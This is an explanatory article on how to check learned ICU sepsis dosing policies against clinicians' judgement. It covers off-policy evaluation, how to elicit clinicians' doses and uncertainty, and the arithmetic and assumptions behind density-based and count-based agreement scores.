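# Checking a learned ICU dosing policy against clinicians: density scores, count scores and their limits

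## What is being checked, and why clinicians are the comparison

A doctor treating sepsis in an intensive care unit has to set and repeatedly adjust the rates of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug such as noradrenaline that raises blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Over the past decade, researchers have built programs that learn from hospital records to recommend both rates. Such a program learns a policy, a rule that maps a patient's condition to a recommended treatment. Its developers cannot simply try the doses on patients and see who survives, so an early check is whether clinicians would have given those doses, or at least accepted them.

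Suppose a 70 kg man has already had 2.1 litres of fluid. His mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is low at 58 mm Hg, and his blood lactate is still high, a sign of poorly supplied tissue. The doctor sets fluid at 100 mL an hour and noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The policy recommends 30 and 0.20 in the same units, which is less than a third of the fluid and twice the drug. Someone has to work out whether the policy's recommendation is a mistake or an improvement.

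### Sepsis and its two drugs

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline. In sepsis, blood vessels relax and leak, blood pools in the veins, and less of it returns to the heart. Fluid refills the vessels, and a vasopressor tightens them, which raises blood pressure and pushes some of the pooled blood back into circulation.

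Both treatments do harm at either extreme. Too little fluid leaves organs short of blood, while too much leaks into the tissues and makes them swell. McMullan and Silversides (2026) explain in *Fluids in sepsis* that this swelling lengthens the distance oxygen has to travel and squeezes the smallest vessels shut. Excess fluid also raises pressure in the veins that drain the kidneys, which lowers urine output, and a doctor may misread that as a reason to give more fluid. The benefit of fluid often fades within an hour. In one trial in adults with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation fails, 48.1% of patients died under an aggressive protocol that gave a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, against 33% under usual care with 2 litres. That protocol also covered vasopressors and transfusions, and Prescott and colleagues point out that its fluid volumes were far above what the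 guideline suggests. They also cite an observational study of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received about 4 litres died less often than those who received 1.6 or 6.1 litres.

Too little vasopressor can leave blood pressure low for a prolonged period, which is associated with higher mortality. Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026), in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, describe disturbed heart rhythms and inadequate blood flow to the limbs at high doses. In one study of 250 patients with septic shock, 34% developed rhythm disturbances, and the risk rose with both the maximum dose of noradrenaline and the length of the infusion. Nobody has established a threshold above which the harm begins. The evidence is also hard to interpret because the sickest patients receive the most drug, so a high dose partly reflects how ill they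 already were.

Guidelines narrow the range of doses but don't settle on one. Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, on low-certainty evidence, and say that no prospective study has compared different starting volumes. The European intensive care society suggests *up to* 30 mL per kilogram. The 70 kg man's 2.1 litres is therefore the minimum under the first suggestion and the maximum under the second. If a patient is still poorly perfused after that much fluid, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) allow either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more.

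The right vasopressor dose is no better defined. There is firmer support for an initial target, a mean pressure of 65 mm Hg, but Hiroto and colleagues find no standard starting dose for noradrenaline. The best time to start the drug is also unclear. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review from September 2026, found that starting early restores pressure sooner but does not improve survival in unselected patients, though some subgroup may benefit. Anthony Gordon, a professor of critical care at Imperial College London, said in IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* that guidelines tell a doctor "on average, what's a good thing to do". No reference book gives the right fluid and vasopressor doses for an individual patient like the man in the bed.

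### Learning a policy from records

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions when the result shows up only later. At each step the program receives a state, which here is a summary of the patient's measurements and history, and picks an action, the two doses. At some point it receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total expected reward. A program can learn a board game by trial and error over millions of games, but a program learning to dose patients has to work from what doctors have already done. For each state, the records contain only the dose the patient received and one eventual outcome, so they don't show what another dose would have done.

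Most later researchers compare their work with the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi, Gordon and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They started from the premise that current dosing is suboptimal and probably harms some patients. They trained the program on 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database from a Boston teaching hospital. They cut each stay into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the steps into 750 states, each a group of similar patients. They split the dose of each drug into five levels, "none" plus four bands of increasing dose, which gives 25 possible actions. The program earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died, with no points awarded in between. It estimated from the records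 how patients moved from state to state under each action, then worked out which action in each state led to the most expected points.

On average, the resulting policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had, as in the invented case above. But the grid is coarse. Its middle vasopressor band runs from 0.08 to 0.22, so the doctor's 0.10 and the policy's 0.20 would count as the same action, even though the policy's dose is twice the doctor's.

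Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, removed the grid. Their policy recommends a continuous dose every hour, using the patient's whole history rather than a snapshot. The reward is still based only on survival. The paper also proposed the P-score and C-score, which measure how a recommended dose compares with the doses clinicians would give.

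Recent policies vary more in form. OVISS, a 2025 reinforcement learning study, addressed only when to add vasopressin, a second-line drug. Hiroto and colleagues report that its policy favoured starting vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of about 0.20, compared with 0.37 for doctors. Some newer systems use language models. In Pei, Bo and colleagues' *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model reads the patient's measurements as labelled text and assigns a probability to each of 25 dose combinations, much the same grid as in 2018. It was trained only to imitate doctors. The system draws eight candidates from this model, and a separate numerical model, trained on outcomes, picks one. Another language model writes a justification after the dose is fixed, so the justification cannot change the treatment.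 Other groups keep the policy numerical and use a language model only to process the clinical notes.

Nearly all of these designs tie the policy to existing practice, though how tightly varies. The AI Clinician left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the records. Li and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards copying clinicians, and Pei and colleagues' system can only choose among doses proposed by a component that imitates clinicians. In their 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues offered as reassurance that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is a low bar, since an even spread across the 25 available actions would put 4% on each.

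### Estimating outcomes without treating anyone

Before anyone consults a clinician, developers usually try to get an answer about survival out of the records themselves. The name for this is off-policy evaluation: estimating from records of past care how patients would fare under a different policy. The commonest approach gives each past patient a weight according to how closely the doctors' decisions happened to match the new policy, and then averages the outcomes. At every step one divides the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that clinicians would. The second number comes from a behaviour policy, an estimate, fitted to records, of how likely clinicians are to choose each dose in a given state. Multiplying these ratios over the whole stay gives the patient's weight:

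weight = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy, b the behaviour policy, aₜ the recorded action at step t and sₜ the state.

The AI Clinician did very well by this kind of estimate. On a second database of 79,073 admissions, its policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

The multiplication can let a few patients determine the whole estimate, a problem statisticians describe as a small effective sample size. For the evaluation, the 2018 team assumed that their policy gives its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action the remaining 1%. If that 1% is spread evenly over 24 alternatives, and clinicians were equally likely to give the recommended dose or a particular alternative, a patient whose doctor departed from the recommendation once counts about 2,400 times less than a patient whose doctor never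 did. A 72-hour record contains up to 18 chances to depart.

Those few patients may also be unusual. The critics Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either drug scored better than the clinicians in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied in 2019 that, when evaluating this policy, the method discards every patient who received either drug, which leaves the healthiest. They argued that their own policy does not benefit in this way because it recommends drugs freely. This answers the extreme case, but it does not change how the weighting works for any other policy, and they concede that where a policy and the clinicians differ, "little inference can be drawn".

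The estimate also depends on the behaviour policy, which is itself an estimate. When the 2018 team refitted the behaviour policy 500 ways and held their own policy fixed, their policy's advantage over clinicians stayed statistically clear in 66.4% of the refits. Refitting also can't correct for information missing from the records. If a doctor gave more noradrenaline because the patient looked grey, and nobody wrote that down, the records will show a high dose followed by a death, with nothing to explain either.

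Newer estimators still have this problem. Pei and colleagues ran two on the same 500 patients, one combining weighting with an outcome model and the other using an outcome model alone. For a policy that picks doses at random, the combined estimator gave −1.50, which is outside the possible range of −1 to 1, while the outcome model gave +0.40. For a policy in the style of the AI Clinician, the two estimates were −0.52 and +0.65. Their own system scored higher than the clinicians on both estimators, which is better evidence than either result alone, but at a second hospital the confidence interval for its advantage included zero.

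Off-policy evaluation still has value, but its estimate is weakest where a policy has something new to offer, because few patients in the records received those doses. Clinicians can judge such a dose even if nobody has ever given it to a similar patient. They can also say what they would have given instead, and they are the ones who would have to act on the advice.

### What "agreement" can mean

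If a panel of intensive care doctors reviews the 70 kg man's chart without being told what anyone else did, we could want three different things from their answers. Published claims that a policy "agrees with clinicians" are not always clear about which is meant.

We can ask whether clinicians would choose the policy's dose and whether they would tolerate it. If most of them would choose a dose near 0.10, then 0.20 is an unusual choice. But a doctor who would set 0.10 herself might take over a patient from a colleague and leave the pump at 0.20. Li and colleagues measure the first with the P-score, which is how likely clinicians are to choose a dose, and the second with the C-score, which is how many clinicians have the dose within their own range of uncertainty. They note that two doses can have equal C-scores and very different P-scores, which should be possible if choosing a dose is different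 from tolerating it.

Neither score shows whether 0.20 is safe for this man. That depends on what happens to him, and doctors can share a habit that does patients no good. McMullan and Silversides describe a study of fluid challenges in intensive care in which half of the patients who did not respond to a first dose of fluid were given more. A panel of doctors from the same units might well have approved the extra fluid.

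Li and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of judging a system against the clinicians it is meant to outperform. They write that, to win a clinician's trust, recommendations have to be close enough to practice to be "considered safe and reasonable", yet "distinct enough to improve patient care". The word "considered" rightly makes this a claim about trust. The two requirements conflict, because a test of agreement would penalise a policy for a real improvement but pass a perfect copy of the doctors that improved nothing. Training a policy to imitate clinicians, as Li and colleagues partly did, also raises its agreement with them before any panel reviews it.

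## Collecting clinicians' doses and their uncertainty

To score either kind of agreement, developers need to know what doses each clinician on a panel would give the same patient in the same hour, and how certain they are. Developers choose cases, show the panel the information the policy had, ask each clinician for a dose and an uncertainty for each drug, and turn each clinician's answers into a probability distribution, called the elicited distribution. Each of these four steps involves a choice that can change the scores.

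### Choosing the cases

Li and colleagues drew their cases at random from the test set, the admissions they had kept out of training. A policy may have partly memorised the doses of its training patients, so agreement on those patients would overstate how well it does on new ones. They also required at least half of the selected patients to have received a vasopressor at some point, because only 35% of patients in the dataset did and a purely random draw could leave few vasopressor doses to compare. Each record had to be at least 48 hours long, so that there was a course of illness to follow.

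Both conditions change what an average score describes. When a patient clearly needs no vasopressor, the policy and the whole panel can easily agree by entering zero. Suppose that clinicians accept the policy's vasopressor dose 95% of the time in patients who never receive the drug and 60% of the time in patients who do. A study with half of each would report 78%, while the dataset's own mix would give 83%. The half-and-half study is the harder test, but its average doesn't estimate the acceptance rate on an ordinary ward and shouldn't be compared with a score from a study with a different mix. Reporting the two groups separately avoids the problem. Separating hours on the drug from hours off it is better still, because a patient who received noradrenaline for six hours also contributes many hours at zero.

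The 48-hour rule excludes patients who died or left intensive care quickly. Those who died early include some of the sickest patients, so a good score doesn't show how the policy would dose such patients.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, chose 12 of their 24 cases by comparing the AI Clinician's doses with the recorded ones. They took three patients where both doses were similar, three where only the vasopressor dose was, three where only the fluid dose was, and three where neither was. This guarantees that the panel sees some disagreements, but it also fixes how often the policy matches the records, so nobody can use those 12 cases to estimate that rate. For the other 12, they divided the whole sepsis dataset into 12 clusters and took a typical patient from each. Researchers who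 want both difficult cases and a representative average could use both methods and average only over the second group, weighting each case by the size of its cluster.

### What the panel sees and enters

The clinicians should see the same information the policy received. Li and colleagues' policy uses 63 measurements and personal details, along with the patient's history and earlier doses, and their screen displays similar data. If the panel could also read the nursing notes, a disagreement might come from the notes rather than from judgement. Nagendran and colleagues laid out their data like the electronic records that British intensive care doctors use, which makes values such as lactate easier to find. The panel should not see the recorded dose for the hour being judged, or anything that happened later.

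Clinicians need to see earlier doses, since nobody changes a pump's rate without knowing the current one. But people who start from a given number tend to adjust too little, a bias that *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes as anchoring. The panel's doses will probably be too close to the previous hour's rate, which favours the recorded action and any policy that changes doses slowly.

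The clinician's dose and the policy's dose must also measure the same quantity. In Li and colleagues' data, the fluid dose is the total volume given over an hour, including rapid infusions, background infusions and blood products. The vasopressor dose is the highest rate during the hour, with other drugs converted to their noradrenaline equivalent. A doctor who would give the 70 kg man 250 mL over 15 minutes and then stop should therefore enter 250 mL. Without clear instructions, she might reasonably enter 1,000, the infusion rate in mL per hour.

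For each drug, the clinician enters a mean and a variance. Li and colleagues use these as the centre and spread of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which is the clinician's elicited distribution. Variance is in squared units, so a doctor who thinks "0.10, give or take 0.03" has to enter 0.0009, the square of her standard deviation. If she types 0.03, her curve comes out nearly six times too wide. With fluids, the same mistake makes the curve too narrow, because a standard deviation of 50 mL an hour, typed as a variance, becomes a standard deviation of about 7.

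In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) advise against asking health professionals for variances and recommend asking for simple quantities that they might observe directly. A dosing screen can easily follow this advice by asking for doses in ordinary units and letting the software calculate the variances.

### What a stated uncertainty means

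The meaning of the variance is a bigger problem than its units. Li and colleagues describe it only as a way to capture "the uncertainty of these clinical decisions", so a doctor who enters 0.10 give or take 0.03 could mean several things. She may be unsure which dose is best for this patient, or she may be giving the range of rates she would tolerate. She may also know that her own choice varies, and that she would choose 0.08 on a quiet morning and 0.12 for the same chart at the end of a night shift.

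A doctor's uncertainty about the best dose is different from the range of doses she would tolerate. She may be sure of her own dose and still tolerate a colleague's. If she can't tell whether a patient's heart is failing, she may be very unsure whether the best fluid volume for the next hour is nothing or 500 mL, but she would refuse to give 500 mL until she had seen an ultrasound. Bojke and colleagues warn of a related confusion, in which experts who are asked how unsure they are report how much patients differ instead. For example, a doctor might give the range of doses she has used across all her patients with septic shock.

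The count score, or C-score, requires the range of doses each clinician would tolerate, because Li and colleagues interpret a value close to 1 as meaning that most clinicians find the dose acceptable. Suppose this range is the central 99% of a normal curve, which extends 2.58 standard deviations either side of the mean. For the doctor who entered 0.10 and 0.03, it runs from 0.02 to 0.18. The policy's 0.20 is outside, so she counts as rejecting it, even if she was describing her doubt about the best dose and would have left the pump at that dose. A second doctor, who has more doubt, enters 0.10 and 0.05, which gives a range from −0.03 to 0.23. She counts as accepting 0.20, but also as accepting no vasopressor at all for a man whose mean pressure is 58.

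More careful arithmetic won't repair this, because the mistake is in the question. The wordings below would separate the meanings.

| What the developers want to know | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the best dose | "Suppose we could find out which noradrenaline rate would be best for this patient over the next hour. Give a rate so low that you see only a 1 in 20 chance the best rate is below it. Give a rate so high that you see only a 1 in 20 chance the best rate is above it. Now give a middle value that the best rate is equally likely to fall above or below." |
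| Range she would tolerate | "You take over this patient with noradrenaline already running. What is the lowest rate you would leave unchanged for the next hour? What is the highest?" |
| Variation in her own choice | "Imagine that you met this same chart on 20 separate shifts. On how many would you give no noradrenaline? On how many would you give up to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10, 0.10 to 0.20, or more than 0.20?" |

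The count score uses clinicians' answers about tolerance directly, without fitting a curve to them. The questions should match how the hospital will use the system, so if it will recommend dose changes, clinicians should be asked which changes they would accept. A doctor may be willing to leave a pump running at 0.20 but not to raise it from 0.10 to 0.20 because a program recommended it.

The 20-shift question suits the density score, or P-score. Developers can also measure this variation directly by showing a few cases twice, weeks apart, with small details changed so that the doctor doesn't recognise them. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, write that fatigue, mood and distraction might change an expert's answers from one session to the next. People probably can't judge these effects on themselves very well, so repeated cases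 are better evidence than their own estimates.

### Where a normal curve fails

Even when the question is clear, a bell curve can misrepresent a doctor's answer, most simply by including negative doses. For example, if a doctor would give a small dose of noradrenaline, 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the curve has 16% of its probability below zero.

A worse case is the doctor who says "most likely none, otherwise about 0.1". If she puts a 70% chance on none and 30% on 0.1, her mean is 0.03 and her standard deviation is about 0.046. The normal curve with those values peaks at 0.03, a dose she never proposed, and about a quarter of it lies below zero. Such answers must be common in sepsis, because whether to start a vasopressor is a separate decision from how much to give. Li and colleagues modelled the hospital records with a behaviour policy that can have several peaks, because clinicians'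 decisions may have them, but each panel member's answer is still represented by a single normal curve.

The normal curve is also symmetric, but the range of doses a doctor would accept often isn't. A doctor who would choose 0.10 might go down to 0.05 and up to 0.25. Any normal range centred on 0.10 that reaches 0.25 also reaches −0.05, which is an impossible dose.

Separate means and variances for the two drugs also leave out any link between them. The clinician may accept as little as 30 mL of fluid an hour provided that noradrenaline goes up to 0.20, and accept noradrenaline at 0.10 provided that fluid stays at 100 mL an hour. Bojke and colleagues suggest handling linked quantities by asking for one given the other. Here, that means holding fluid at the policy's rate and asking which noradrenaline rates would be acceptable with it. This question has to come after the clinician has given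 her own doses, for reasons explained below.

For the density score, it is better to first ask the clinician for the chance that she would give none of the drug. She then supposes that she does give some, and states a middle dose, a low dose she would go below only 5% of the time, and a high dose she would go above only 5% of the time. If q is her chance of giving none and f is the density of her dose when she gives some, her distribution has a spike of probability q at zero and density (1 − q) f(a) at doses a above zero. Because the spike has a probability rather than a density, the density score will need a separate rule for zero doses.

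The analyst still has to fit a probability distribution to the three stated points. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. One spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring points. The other, the metalog, is a smooth curve that can lean to one side and can stop at a boundary such as zero. When the researchers removed two of the five points that experts had given, neither method recovered them well from the other three.

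So the shape of the curve between the points is partly the analyst's guess, and more so beyond the outer points. A 99% range ends beyond those outer points, outside anything the clinician has stated. This is a good reason to base the count score on the lowest and highest acceptable doses, which don't require a curve.

### How overconfident the panel is likely to be

When researchers ask experts for a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the range is usually too narrow. Rongen and colleagues reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts from many fields had answered questions with known answers. They tested whether the true values were distributed as each expert's stated percentages implied, and only 27% of the experts passed at the usual 5% significance level. Medical knowledge doesn't obviously prevent this overconfidence. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size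 of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% ranges for four outcomes of the pandemic. An expert's ranges contained 1.82 of the four outcomes on average, when they should have contained three.

The confidence level requested may also have little effect on the range people give. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes software developers who estimated how long tasks would take and gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. *Health Opportunity Costs*, which had little time with its clinicians, asked for 80% ranges because these typically show less overconfidence. If people give the same range regardless, asking for a lower percentage makes them look less overconfident without improving their judgment.

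Bojke and colleagues recommend asking for the low, high and middle values separately, because a single request for a range leads people to focus on a few obvious possibilities. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, studied a four-step format for the same purpose. The expert gives a low value, a high value and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the low and high values. The format is sensible, but *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* points out that it doesn't define whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, or how the remaining probability is spread outside the range, so a density score would need extra questions.

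Asking clinicians to fill in a whole distribution, as in the 20-shift question, may not reduce overconfidence. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) expected this kind of task to make people consider more possibilities. In 10 experiments, they had some participants assign probabilities to every possible outcome before rating their confidence in a prediction, and this usually made them more confident. The participants were predicting sports results and other people's preferences, so the effect may not carry over to doctors setting doses. The question is still a reasonable way to record a distribution, since Bojke and colleagues found in their own experiments that this style of question represents uncertainty about as accurately as asking for percentiles.

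All of this evidence depends on questions with known answers, and nobody knows the best noradrenaline rate for the 70 kg man. The tolerated range has no external answer to check against, because it is a report of what the doctor would do. Developers can instead check whether her answers are consistent. If she says her limit is 0.18, they can later show her a similar patient with the pump at 0.16 or 0.20 and see whether she leaves the rate unchanged.

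For the question about the best dose, researchers can use calibration questions, which have answers they know and the clinician doesn't. The rest of the hospital record supplies many of these, such as what the patient's mean pressure was an hour later or what his next lactate was. In *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors for the management of natural resources*, researchers put such questions in the same format as the real ones so that they also served as practice. Training seems to help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students forecasting American football games.

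Calibration questions can show that an expert judges uncertainty very poorly, but they can't confirm that the expert judges it well. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, calculate that a proper test needs at least 50 questions per expert, while 10 to 30 is realistic. In one of their examples, 21 experts gave 90% ranges for 16 questions. The two best experts' ranges contained the true value 14 and 12 times. Sixteen questions were too few to establish that even the expert who scored 14 was well calibrated.

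Dropping or down-weighting a clinician who does badly would be a mistake, because a dosing panel represents the clinicians who treat patients, including overconfident ones. Rongen and colleagues found that weighting experts by performance gives more accurate combined estimates, but those experts were estimating facts. Bojke and colleagues also recommend equal weights. Developers can instead recalculate the scores with every range 50% wider. If the policy then scores much better, narrow ranges caused much of its original low score.

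### Collecting the doses before revealing the policy's

The panel's doses are useful as a comparison only if each clinician chose them alone, because a group that talks first may converge on one dose and lose the differences that both scores are meant to capture. Bojke and colleagues recommend recruiting at least five experts with a range of views, including some from outside the team that developed the task, and having each answer individually before any discussion. Li and colleagues' pilot had three clinicians, all from the hospital trust linked to the authors' own college.

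Having clinicians choose their doses before they see the policy's matters even more. Nagendran and colleagues measured how seeing a policy's dose affects doctors' choices. They gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each, the first four for practice, and asked them to set fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. In the baseline condition, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either the spread of doses that doctors had given to similar patients in the MIMIC-III records, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a simple explanation. Each doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

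| Added information | Fluid shift from baseline (mL/h) | p-value | Vasopressor shift from baseline (µg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

These shifts ignore direction, so part of each one is ordinary variation between groups of doctors. The 70 mL shift in the first row, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, suggests how large that part may be. The AI's influence was still clear for both drugs, and the explanation had no noticeable further effect. For the 70 kg man, a shift of 0.05 towards the policy would raise the doctor's dose from 0.10 to 0.15, halfway to the policy's recommendation.

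Doctors' doses also became more scattered when the added information pointed to a higher dose than the baseline average, and less scattered when it pointed to a lower one. Recruiting doctors sceptical of AI would probably not prevent these effects, because doctors' attitudes to AI had no significant association with how closely they followed it.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) had radiotherapy doctors choose a dose for each patient, showed them an AI's recommendation, and had them choose again. The doctors changed 57% of their 72 decisions for lung cancer and 47% of their 72 for liver cancer, mostly in the AI's direction, and they agreed with one another more afterwards. A developer who collected only the second set of doses would find the policy close to clinical practice and the clinicians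 largely in agreement, but showing the recommendation would have caused some of that closeness and agreement.

The screen should therefore lock each clinician's doses and ranges before it reveals any recommendation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, 19 intensive care physicians gave a dose and then saw the AI's in each scenario before moving to the next. For a scoring study, it is safer to collect doses for every case before revealing any recommendations, because a doctor who has seen a few may notice that the policy tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor, and start to lean that way herself. A second pass can then show her each recommendation, ask whether she would carry it out, and store the answers separately.

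In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors entered two numbers per case and spent about 80 seconds on each, in sessions of roughly 45 minutes. Asking each clinician for tolerated limits, percentiles and the chance of giving no drug, for both drugs, will considerably reduce the number of cases that fit in a session. If a question must be dropped, it should be the 20-shift question, because repeating a few cases can measure the same variation.

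## Scoring how probable a dose is among clinicians

Once every clinician on the panel has an elicited distribution, the density score, or P-score, takes only a few lines of arithmetic. At the recommended dose, read off the height of each clinician's curve, add the heights, and divide by the number of clinicians. If clinician i stated a dose μᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ, and the panel has n members, the score of a dose a is

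P(a) = [f₁(a) + f₂(a) + … + fₙ(a)] / n

where fᵢ(a) = exp(−(a − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²) / (σᵢ√(2π)) is the height of the clinician's normal curve.

### Three clinicians, three doses

Suppose three clinicians see the chart of the 70 kg man. Clinician A would give an average of 50 mL of fluid an hour, with a standard deviation of 20. B would average 100, with a standard deviation of 30, and C would average 200, with a standard deviation of 40. The columns below show three doses a policy might recommend.

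| Height of the curve (per mL/h) | 50 mL/h | 100 mL/h | 150 mL/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 ± 20) | 0.01995 | 0.00088 | 0.00000 |
| B (100 ± 30) | 0.00332 | 0.01330 | 0.00332 |
| C (200 ± 40) | 0.00001 | 0.00044 | 0.00457 |
| P-score (average) | 0.0078 | 0.0049 | 0.0026 |

The dose of 50 scores highest because A is the most confident clinician. Every curve encloses an area of 1, so a narrower curve must be taller, and A's peak is twice as high as C's. The clinicians' preferred doses score 0.0078, 0.0049 and 0.0033, in order of the clinicians' confidence. If A had entered a standard deviation of 40 instead of 20, the score for 50 would drop to 0.0044 and the score for 100 would rise to 0.0061, so 100 would rank above 50 even though no clinician had changed their preferred dose.

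Experts often state ranges that are too narrow, so the panel member who decides the ranking may just be the most overconfident one. In the original case, the policy recommended 30 mL an hour where the doctor gave 100. This panel would score those doses at 0.0043 and 0.0049, which makes the policy look almost as conventional as the doctor, but 93% of the policy's score comes from A.

### Density and probability

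The P-score is a probability density, although Li and colleagues describe it as the probability of choosing an action. Multiplying it by the width of a small dose range gives the approximate probability of a dose in that range. A score of 0.0078 per mL/h at 50 mL/h, for example, means that a clinician picked at random from the panel has a chance of roughly 0.0078 × 10, or 8%, of giving between 45 and 55 mL/h. The chance of giving exactly 50 mL/h is zero. Unlike a probability, a density can also exceed 1.

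### What averaging the curves assumes

Statisticians call a weighted average of several people's distributions a linear opinion pool. The idea goes back at least to 1961, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). It started as a proposal for groups that have to make one decision and agree on what they want, but disagree about how likely things are. The group would act on the pooled distribution. The P-score is the height of an equally weighted pool at one dose.

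The pool is the distribution of doses that results from picking a clinician at random and then drawing a dose from her curve. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when different ways of combining probabilities are correct, and averaging is correct when the uncertainty is about which of several sources applies. A patient's dose depends on who is on duty, so averaging suits the P-score if each curve describes how the clinician's own choice would vary. If the curves instead describe doubt about the best dose, the panel has given three estimates of a single unknown quantity, and averaging is harder to justify.

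The best-known criticism of linear pools is that they are too spread out. Penn (2026) gives the formulas in *bayprior*, a software package for combining expert opinion. The pool's mean is the average of the clinicians' means, and its variance is the average of σᵢ² + μᵢ², minus the square of the pool's mean. For A, B and C, the pool has a mean of 117 mL an hour and a standard deviation of 70, far larger than any of them stated. Disagreement among them about the dose accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

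The averaged distribution is meant to describe which doses clinicians would give, so it should be wide when they disagree widely. In forecasting, that width would be a defect. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, build on earlier proofs that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a forecast that is no longer calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) adds that the averaged forecast is underconfident, and more so the more its members disagree.

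More important for dosing, no single member of a linear pool can rule out a dose. C's curve is practically zero at 50 mL an hour, yet 50 gets the top score. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this with the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the members' probabilities, so a single zero rules out an outcome. With A, B and C, the logarithmic pool would give 100 the top score, about twice that of 50.

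That rule relies on the part of the curve that clinicians describe least well, though it may look safer. A dose of 50 is nearly four standard deviations below C's dose. She never said anything about doses that far out, so the near-zero value comes only from assuming a normal curve. If developers want a veto, they should ask C for the lowest rate she would accept, which is the kind of answer the count score uses.

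### Two definitions in one paper

The formula above follows the text of Li and colleagues' paper. The caption of their figure defines the score differently, as the integral of the action against the panel's combined density. The two definitions agree for a single dose. But Li and colleagues' policy, like the clinicians, outputs a normal distribution for each drug, with mean m and standard deviation s. The integral then multiplies the policy's density by the panel's density at every dose and adds up the products, which gives the average P-score of doses drawn at random from the policy.

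For normal curves, the integral has a short closed form. Draw one dose from the policy and, independently, one from clinician i. The difference between them is normal, with mean m − μᵢ and variance s² + σᵢ². The integral adds up all the ways the two draws can coincide, so it equals the density of that difference at zero. This is the height, at the policy's mean, of a normal curve centred on the clinician's dose with the two variances added:

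P(m, s) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(m; μᵢ, σᵢ² + s²)

Here N(m; μ, v) is the normal density at m with mean μ and variance v. To compare the meanings of words, *Multimodal Word Distributions* (2017) derives the same result for mixtures of normal curves, so the formula extends to a policy with several peaks.

In effect, the integral widens every clinician's curve by the policy's own uncertainty. The table shows what this does to the example.

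| Policy's standard deviation (mL/h) | Mean of 50 mL/h | Mean of 100 mL/h | Mean of 150 mL/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single dose) | 0.0078 | 0.0049 | 0.0026 |
| 20 | 0.0061 | 0.0049 | 0.0030 |
| 60 | 0.0038 | 0.0042 | 0.0036 |

Uncertainty lowers a policy's score if its mean is close to a dose that clinicians prefer, and raises it if the mean is further away. Making the policy slightly less certain lowers a clinician's contribution to the score if the policy's mean is within √(σᵢ² + s²) of her dose, and raises it otherwise. At a standard deviation of 60, the policy scores about the same whatever it recommends, even if few clinicians prefer doses near its mean.

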